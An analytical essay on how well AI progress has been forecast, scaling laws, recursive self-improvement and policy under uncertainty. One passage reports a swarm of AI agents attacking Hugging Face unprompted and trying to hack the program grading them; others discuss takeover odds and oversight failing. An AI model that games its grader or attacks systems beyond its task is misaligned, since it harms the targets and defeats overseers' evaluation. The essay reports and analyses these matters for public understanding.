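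Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, looks at three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across all four outcomes, the average probabilities they gave were 9.7 and 24.6 per cent. Scored as yes-or-no questions, these forecasts earned superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and specialists 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything. The four misses are not independent, however, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have got all of them wrong.

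The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually removed. So they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still showed no advantage over the rule. This is partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

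A different group, forecasting one year ahead, did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
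| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters had found the survey through the organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, so they were not typical experts. They still underestimated scores on OSWorld and Cybench, but they were almost exactly right about two other benchmarks and too optimistic about one. People who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly can therefore forecast benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, which means the errors of 2022 don't show that AI benchmarks are unpredictable.

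The forecasters did worse on risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI explains that many forecasters had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50 per cent every time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

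The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and superforecasters. In spring 2026 it asked them how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by METR's time horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

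The expert median implies a doubling about every seven months. A four-month doubling time would have taken the horizon past six hours by the end of December. The panel seems to have expected the recent pace to slow, which wasn't unreasonable, but within three weeks that expectation had made its forecast less accurate.

### AI 2027 and the boldest forecasts

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, made forecasts specific enough to check and far more aggressive than those of the expert panel. In it, companies fully automate coding in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In 2021, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario of the following five years that was largely accurate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Among the misses it lists, American limits on chip exports to China and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came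 sooner than he had predicted, and a wave of AI propaganda that he expected did not appear.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) assesses the group's own scenario by estimating how fast each quantity moved compared with the pace in the scenario. A figure of 100 per cent means on schedule, and 50 per cent means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65 per cent, though the group later put it at about 75 per cent.

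The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to a yearly rate of about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. One of the graders commented in Second Thoughts that revenue has since moved further ahead of the forecast. Coding time horizons were growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a central version of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

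The forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research scored worst. This was largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025, so it had further to rise to match the forecast than they first thought.

Even at 65 per cent of the scenario's planned speed, the calculation has AI moving from automated coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75 per cent, superintelligence would arrive in about December 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved their original estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates all assume that the second half of the scenario will be off by about as much as the first. The first half consists of measurable trends, but the second depends on AI speeding up its own development, about which the grading provides little evidence.

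Some public predictions for 2025 fared worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. It rates as false one forecaster's prediction, made with 60 per cent confidence, that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Because the forecaster gave only 60 per cent, the miss was moderate, with a squared error of 0.36 out of a possible 1. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds that only one of five settled predictions came true, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The misses include Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The site picks the loudest claims, so its tally doesn't show how well careful forecasters do.

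Forecasts made several years ahead by people without a strong prior belief in fast progress have usually predicted that AI's abilities would arrive later than they did. In one-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely, this is only a tendency, as SWE-bench shows. The evidence is weaker for another common claim, that AI's effects on the world arrive later than enthusiasts expect. Public concern, propaganda and the use of agents at work all lagged behind the bolder forecasts, but revenue grew almost twice as fast as even an enthusiastic crowd expected, and OpenAI issued its weapons warning although most of that crowd had bet that it wouldn't.

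### How wide the distributions are

AI 2027's title gives a false impression of what its authors believed. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they were finishing, his median was later, and the scenario had become an illustration of how an early arrival might go.

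A single year is a poor summary of Kokotajlo's forecast. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces his probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. One of the best-known believers in short timelines therefore gives a 10 per cent chance that the wait will last another quarter of a century or more.

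Other forecasts are wider still. Ord's own median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three years to a hundred. He argues that plans should cover the whole range. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 per cent by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the forecasts of the institute's panel came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's uncertainty.

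Wide probability distributions are an honest way to express uncertainty, but they are hard to test. Suppose no AI of the kind Kokotajlo describes exists at the end of 2028. He gave that outcome a 73 per cent chance, and a sceptic might have given it 95 per cent. The result would favour the sceptic by odds of only 1.3 to 1, which is too little to refute the short-timeline camp.

### Why definitions move the date by decades

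The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI much later than Kokotajlo does, with a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thinks 80 per cent likely. For the experts, that implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so it becomes more likely than not some years later.

The definition of AGI is demanding because a system on sale must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 researchers that used a looser definition, a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22 per cent said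 that such a system already exists. The poll is small, but the contrast with a median forecast of 2050 is too large to put down to chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make it possible to see how each added requirement lowers the odds. They break the arrival of AGI into ten steps and estimate the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened:

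- Inventing the algorithms (60 per cent) and a way for AI to learn faster than people (40 per cent) gives 24 per cent.
- Running it for less than $25 an hour (16 per cent) brings the total down to about 4 per cent.
- Building cheap robots, making enough chips and power, and avoiding delay from regulation, caution, war, pandemics and depressions leaves 0.4 per cent.

The same estimates give probabilities that differ 60-fold depending on whether "AGI" means a working design or cheap machines doing most of the world's work. But definitions don't explain all the disagreement. The judges of the contest the essay was entered in also defined the event as AI doing nearly all valuable work at a cost comparable to human labour, and they put its chance at about 10 to 45 per cent.

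A forecast can also be about what AI could do or about what people actually use it for. Alexander gives even odds that more than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Two officials reading the same timeline could therefore need to prepare for different dates, with one worried about stolen model weights facing a date a decade earlier than one worried about unemployment.

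Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of staff at Anthropic, where the study was done, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Staff see unreleased models and know the company's plans, which should make them better informed. But people who doubt that AI will go far are also less likely to choose to work there. Nobody can separate these two explanations until 2030.

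### Which forecasts have earned trust

For a benchmark with an established trend, it is reasonable to place some trust in the median forecast of well-informed forecasters up to a year ahead. In Epoch AI's comparison, the largest error on a benchmark was 20 percentage points, and forecasts were more often too low than too high. A policymaker can plan around such a forecast if the plan would still work if the score were reached several months early. For forecasts two or three years ahead, expert medians have been too low often enough that a simple trend line is a better starting point.

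Forecasts of money, public opinion and misuse have been less reliable. Even one year ahead, the median forecast was off by a factor of two for revenue and three for public concern. The errors were in opposite directions, so no single correction would fix both. Better data might help, because forecasters had years of benchmark scores to extend but very few figures on how AI affects the world.

Forecasters have no track record on AGI dates, and their accuracy on shorter-term questions doesn't help much in choosing among those dates. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on settled questions and their views of long-term risks. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. These results give an official little reason to adopt the AGI date of the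 forecaster with the best score.

AI systems may improve some of these forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the AI systems' success has been in forecasting events a few months away.

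Governments more often need to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail the best human forecasters.

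## Which abilities come next, and whether AI speeds up its own development

Trend lines and expert panels can both extend a known score, but they need a score to start from. The direction of AI progress, the other half of premise 1, often involves abilities that nobody has yet thought to measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from older benchmarks. In 2013 an analyst could have extended speech recognition scores to get a reasonable estimate for 2015, but those scores would not have suggested that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

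### What training loss leaves out

The best-established law in the field is about training loss. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred models and fitted this formula to the results:

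*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. For Chinchilla, the paper's own model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Making *N* and *D* each ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.81.

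That is roughly the difference between giving the correct token a 14 per cent chance and a 16 per cent chance. The change is almost no help in predicting whether the larger model will be able to find a flaw in a bank's software, because the loss is an average over every kind of text, and the few tokens that depend on a particular skill hardly affect it.

The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that scaling laws for that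 stage remain largely unpublished.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters.

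Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates most of these sudden jumps in ability. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the pass rate goes from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly.

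Forecasters could in principle track *p* in small models and see the jump coming. The jump still matters to officials, because a program with one wrong line usually fails. Forecasters would also have to choose the right ability and the right finer measure in advance, and even then the method often fails. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

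### Mathematics, hacking and biology

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, though Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in the meantime. New results in mathematics have followed. BetaKit (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and that one recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If he is right, the forecaster who expected this in 2025 was off by less than a year.

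AI models' hacking ability has also improved faster than expected. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests how well models carry out cyberattacks on their own, found this year that the newest models performed above the trend it had fitted to earlier ones.

In biology, by contrast, a randomized trial with models from mid-2025 found that access to AI did not significantly help novices with laboratory work. The result doesn't rule out some benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. But it means a model can score well enough on biology tests for its developer to issue a warning, as OpenAI did, without making an untrained person much better at laboratory work.

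A plausible explanation for the difference between these fields is that results are easier to check in some than in others. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate many mathematics problems, keep the answers that check out, and use them to train the next model. A computer can also check quickly whether an attack on a practice network has worked. A cell culture takes days and requires manual work. An analyst who expected fast progress wherever checking is easy would have got the order of these three fields right, which is more than premise 1 allows. However, this rule is partly based on hindsight, and it gives no dates.

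Forecasting behaviour is harder still. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. Christiano argues that training rewards high scores and so produces models that increasingly cheat to get them. That explains why agents might try to hack a grader, but not why hundreds of them would cooperate to break into another company.

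### If AI does the research

AI research has many tasks that are easy to check, such as making a training program run faster. If AI takes over enough of them, past trends will no longer show how fast to expect progress. This possibility, called recursive self-improvement, is the largest unknown in any AI forecast, and people who argue about it often mean different things. A July note from METR (2026) finds the term applied to any use of AI to improve AI, which AI companies already do, to a feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and to development with no people involved.

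A simple model shows what separates the first from the second. Software efficiency is how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

After each doubling of efficiency, the same chips do twice as much research a month. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Since the chips do that research twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

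| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1.4 months | about 2 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 19 months | about 8 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2, the formula then gives infinitely many more doublings within the following year, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the growth. At *r* = 0.8, progress dwindles unless companies add chips. The two values differ by only 0.4, and nobody can measure *r* precisely enough to tell them apart.

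Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency grows with how fast research effort grows. They take both to have tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1, the boundary. But the estimates of efficiency growth that they review range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those figures make *r* about 0.4 and 2.1. The figure for research effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI assistants.

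Chips will improve too. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summarises a paper in which four economists and researchers model AI improving hardware and the wider economy as well as software. They also found that fully automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold for explosive growth. But research on chips yields about five times the return of research on software, so automating 20 per cent of hardware research would be enough by itself. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, now works at Anthropic.

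### How strong the feedback is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how close the current mixture of people and AI is to an acceleration that would continue without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which is *r* and which they set at 1;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index;
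- the number of points that come from a given proportional gain in efficiency, about 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, which requires one more point on the index to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

To estimate roughly how much a point adds now, the economists compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which comes to 9 per cent a point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that progress is below the threshold but getting closer to it.

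This conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. In METR's July note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They identify the effect of better models on the rate of discovery as the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

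Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more confident that an intelligence explosion is far away. He calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. In Noahpinion's summary of his case, AI automates only short pieces of the research process, each further gain takes more compute and money, and progress had shown no sign of speeding up.

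Several findings support the first two points. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for an experiment to finish. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each one per cent improvement taking roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions.

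It is unclear how far that result applies inside the companies, where people and AI work together. The natural way to find out would be to compare people working with and without AI, but such trials are getting harder to run. METR (2026) explains in a February update on its trials with programmers that developers now expect so much from AI that the study misses many of the tasks where AI would help most, and probably some of the keenest AI users. METR therefore considers its estimate of the gain from AI a likely lower bound.

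### What METR found at Anthropic

Naam's third point, that progress was not speeding up, has held up least well. He wrote in September, when Anthropic was also reporting no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. But it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. According to thezvi, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up then rose from at least 1.5 times in one model's documentation to 1.7 times in the next.

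METR published its own findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Besides the 1.9-fold rise in the growth of benchmark scores, it judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in this conclusion.

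METR itself points out some of the study's weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions critics who object to this lack of public evidence and attribute the gains to fast-growing spending on compute.

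METR says it is confident that faster growth in *training* compute was not the cause. That leaves the compute used for experiments and for running AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. So the critics and METR may both be partly right, with AI doing more of the research but needing a lot of chips to do it.

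Staff impressions don't help much in estimating the size of the effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A doubling of speed also doesn't show whether *r* is above or below 1. While AI is taking over work from people, research effort grows quickly and progress speeds up either way. The difference appears only once AI does nearly all the work and further gains have to come from better AI alone. Waiting for complete automation before worrying about speed would be a mistake. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for missing the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR's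 November assessment, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, found that Anthropic's public report in August still understated how fast things were moving.

AI progress could speed up on Anthropic's index without speeding up everywhere. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared Anthropic's index with Epoch's when Claude Mythos came out. Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agent tasks, which he thinks matter more for starting a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at messier kinds of work,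 so the feedback would affect which abilities improve as well as how fast.

### Forecasts of much faster progress

Many forecasters have shortened their timelines since METR's report. Most had not expected its findings. Thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In the Hinton Lectures, a series of three talks in Toronto in November, Christiano based his forecast of much faster gains within a year or two on what had happened in mathematics. There, AI went from providing modest help to producing many results in a few months. He argued that machine learning is similar enough to mathematics that the same could happen there. He granted that machine learning is messier and more constrained by compute shortages, but companies are also investing far more in automating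 it. He thinks AI progress will slow eventually, but sees "no evidence" that it will within four years.

The comparison is weakest at the point he concedes. A model can test a proof by reasoning alone, but it can test a new way of training large models only by training one. This suggests that progress would jump in the parts of AI research where tests are quick and cheap, and be slower in the rest. *r* is hard to estimate because we don't know how much the slower parts would hold back overall progress.

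Christiano also sees a high risk of AI taking over within three years, with roughly even odds of a takeover if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way. He says no quantitative model or comparable set of past cases supports any such number, so each is a personal opinion, though he has worked on the problem for over a decade.

Others who take the possibility seriously give a wide range of dates. A September paper by 22 researchers tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI would automate research projects that last months. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, disagreeing with the AI Futures Project. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

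Companies could reduce some of this uncertainty fairly easily by sharing figures that Cunningham and colleagues list, including how fast their efficiency is growing, how they split research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends withholding exactly what is driving the speed-up, saying that it is commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but a much weaker one to giving them to a government in confidence, since Anthropic has already shown many of them to METR.

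## What follows from not knowing: leave AI alone, prepare, or stop

Premise 2, that nobody can govern what nobody can forecast, is false as a general rule. No seismologist can predict the year in which the next large earthquake will hit Tokyo or Los Angeles, yet building codes protect people there by requiring frames and foundations that can withstand strong shaking.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that engineers do use a forecast, which covers how often strong shaking will hit a town but not when. Seismologists can estimate this even where nobody alive remembers strong shaking, because instruments have recorded huge numbers of small earthquakes, and in most regions an earthquake one point higher on the magnitude scale is about ten times rarer. European codes typically require ordinary buildings to survive shaking so strong that there is only a 10 per cent chance of worse within 50 years.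 The reply narrows premise 2 to the claim that governing a danger requires knowing how often it strikes, though not when.

AI has no historical record comparable to that of earthquakes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Unlike earthquakes, which don't depend on what people think of them, the danger from AI also depends on what companies choose to build.

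Building codes work because the harm an event does depends partly on what it hits, and the same is true of AI. A hospital that patches its software and keeps offline backups is safer from cyberattacks, whether they come from a criminal, a government or an AI agent. The hospital can know this without knowing how often attacks happen, but it needs a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend.

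### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that being unable to foresee AI's effects is a reason to go ahead with it. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what they would change, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He says that anyone replaying history would still want the printing press, even though it spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people who argue about AI for long enough become too pessimistic, because it is easier to imagine everything ending than how a changed society would hold together.

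Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander looks for a valid argument for Cowen's conclusion and tests each candidate by applying it to a hypothetical case in which a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity depend on which past events are counted. Major inventions have never done so, which would put the chance close to zero. But by Alexander's count, species in human ancestry have given rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, and the newcomers replaced their predecessors every time. Nor is extinction unlikely just because it is one of many possible futures. Aliens arriving on Earth might be traders, missionaries or scientists, but listing a hundred possibilities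 doesn't give each a 1 per cent chance, because thinking up more possibilities doesn't make the dangerous ones less likely. A danger also shouldn't count as zero because nobody has proved it. Some doctors reasoned that way when they dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people before anyone had studied it.

Alexander's replies are convincing, but his own rule of assigning a 50 per cent probability in total ignorance has a similar problem, because the same ignorance can produce different results depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model in which four barriers could prevent AI from destroying humanity: technical obstacles, a ban, AI with harmless goals, and people's ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per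 cent. But some methods of oversight rely on trustworthy AI or on a ban, so they fail when those barriers fail. Allowing for this raises the figure to 10.4 per cent. Adding four more barriers that nobody has thought of yet lowers the original figure to 0.39 per cent.

Cowen has a better argument that Alexander doesn't address. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people cannot choose to keep things as they are. If Americans hold back, they may get a Chinese version of the same problem, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. He may be right, but his argument relies on political forecasts rather than agnosticism. Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, also forecast a crisis over what it means to be a person.

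Cowen does support work on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He objects to people who would reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of an uncertain risk, according to the episode description reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner also rejects both a permanent shutdown and a free-for-all, and proposes a crash programme of alignment research modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines.

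### Probabilities too weak to justify a law

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that nobody can put a meaningful number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster might justify such a number to a sceptic. Car insurers can point to similar past cases, but human extinction caused by AI has no precedent. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

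A good record on other questions wouldn't show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000-fold. Her mistakes add only about one three-millionth of a point to her average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. Showing that a perfect forecaster was better would take on the order of a trillion scored forecasts. That calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the number would be nearer 80,000 by a rough calculation, still far more than anyone could collect.

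They conclude that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that attaching a percentage to a guess doesn't make it a justification. They accept forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects because events can prove those wrong.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee replies that probabilities are a way to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to ask for them, though it doesn't help with extinction, which nobody could score. A reader of the original essay also objects that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise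 or lower it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. The paper calls this aim resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from shocks that nobody has foreseen. It recommends early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and support for institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. These measures would be useful whether AI remains an ordinary technology or becomes superintelligent.

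Other measures reduce one danger but increase another. Making powerful models freely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still do it, cautiously, and be ready to change course. Someone who takes superintelligence more seriously could reasonably refuse, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

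### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against it. A strong version requires whoever creates the danger to prove that an activity is safe before starting it. For AI, the weak version supports most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The strong version would stop companies from training new frontier models, because no developer can prove that its next model will be safe.

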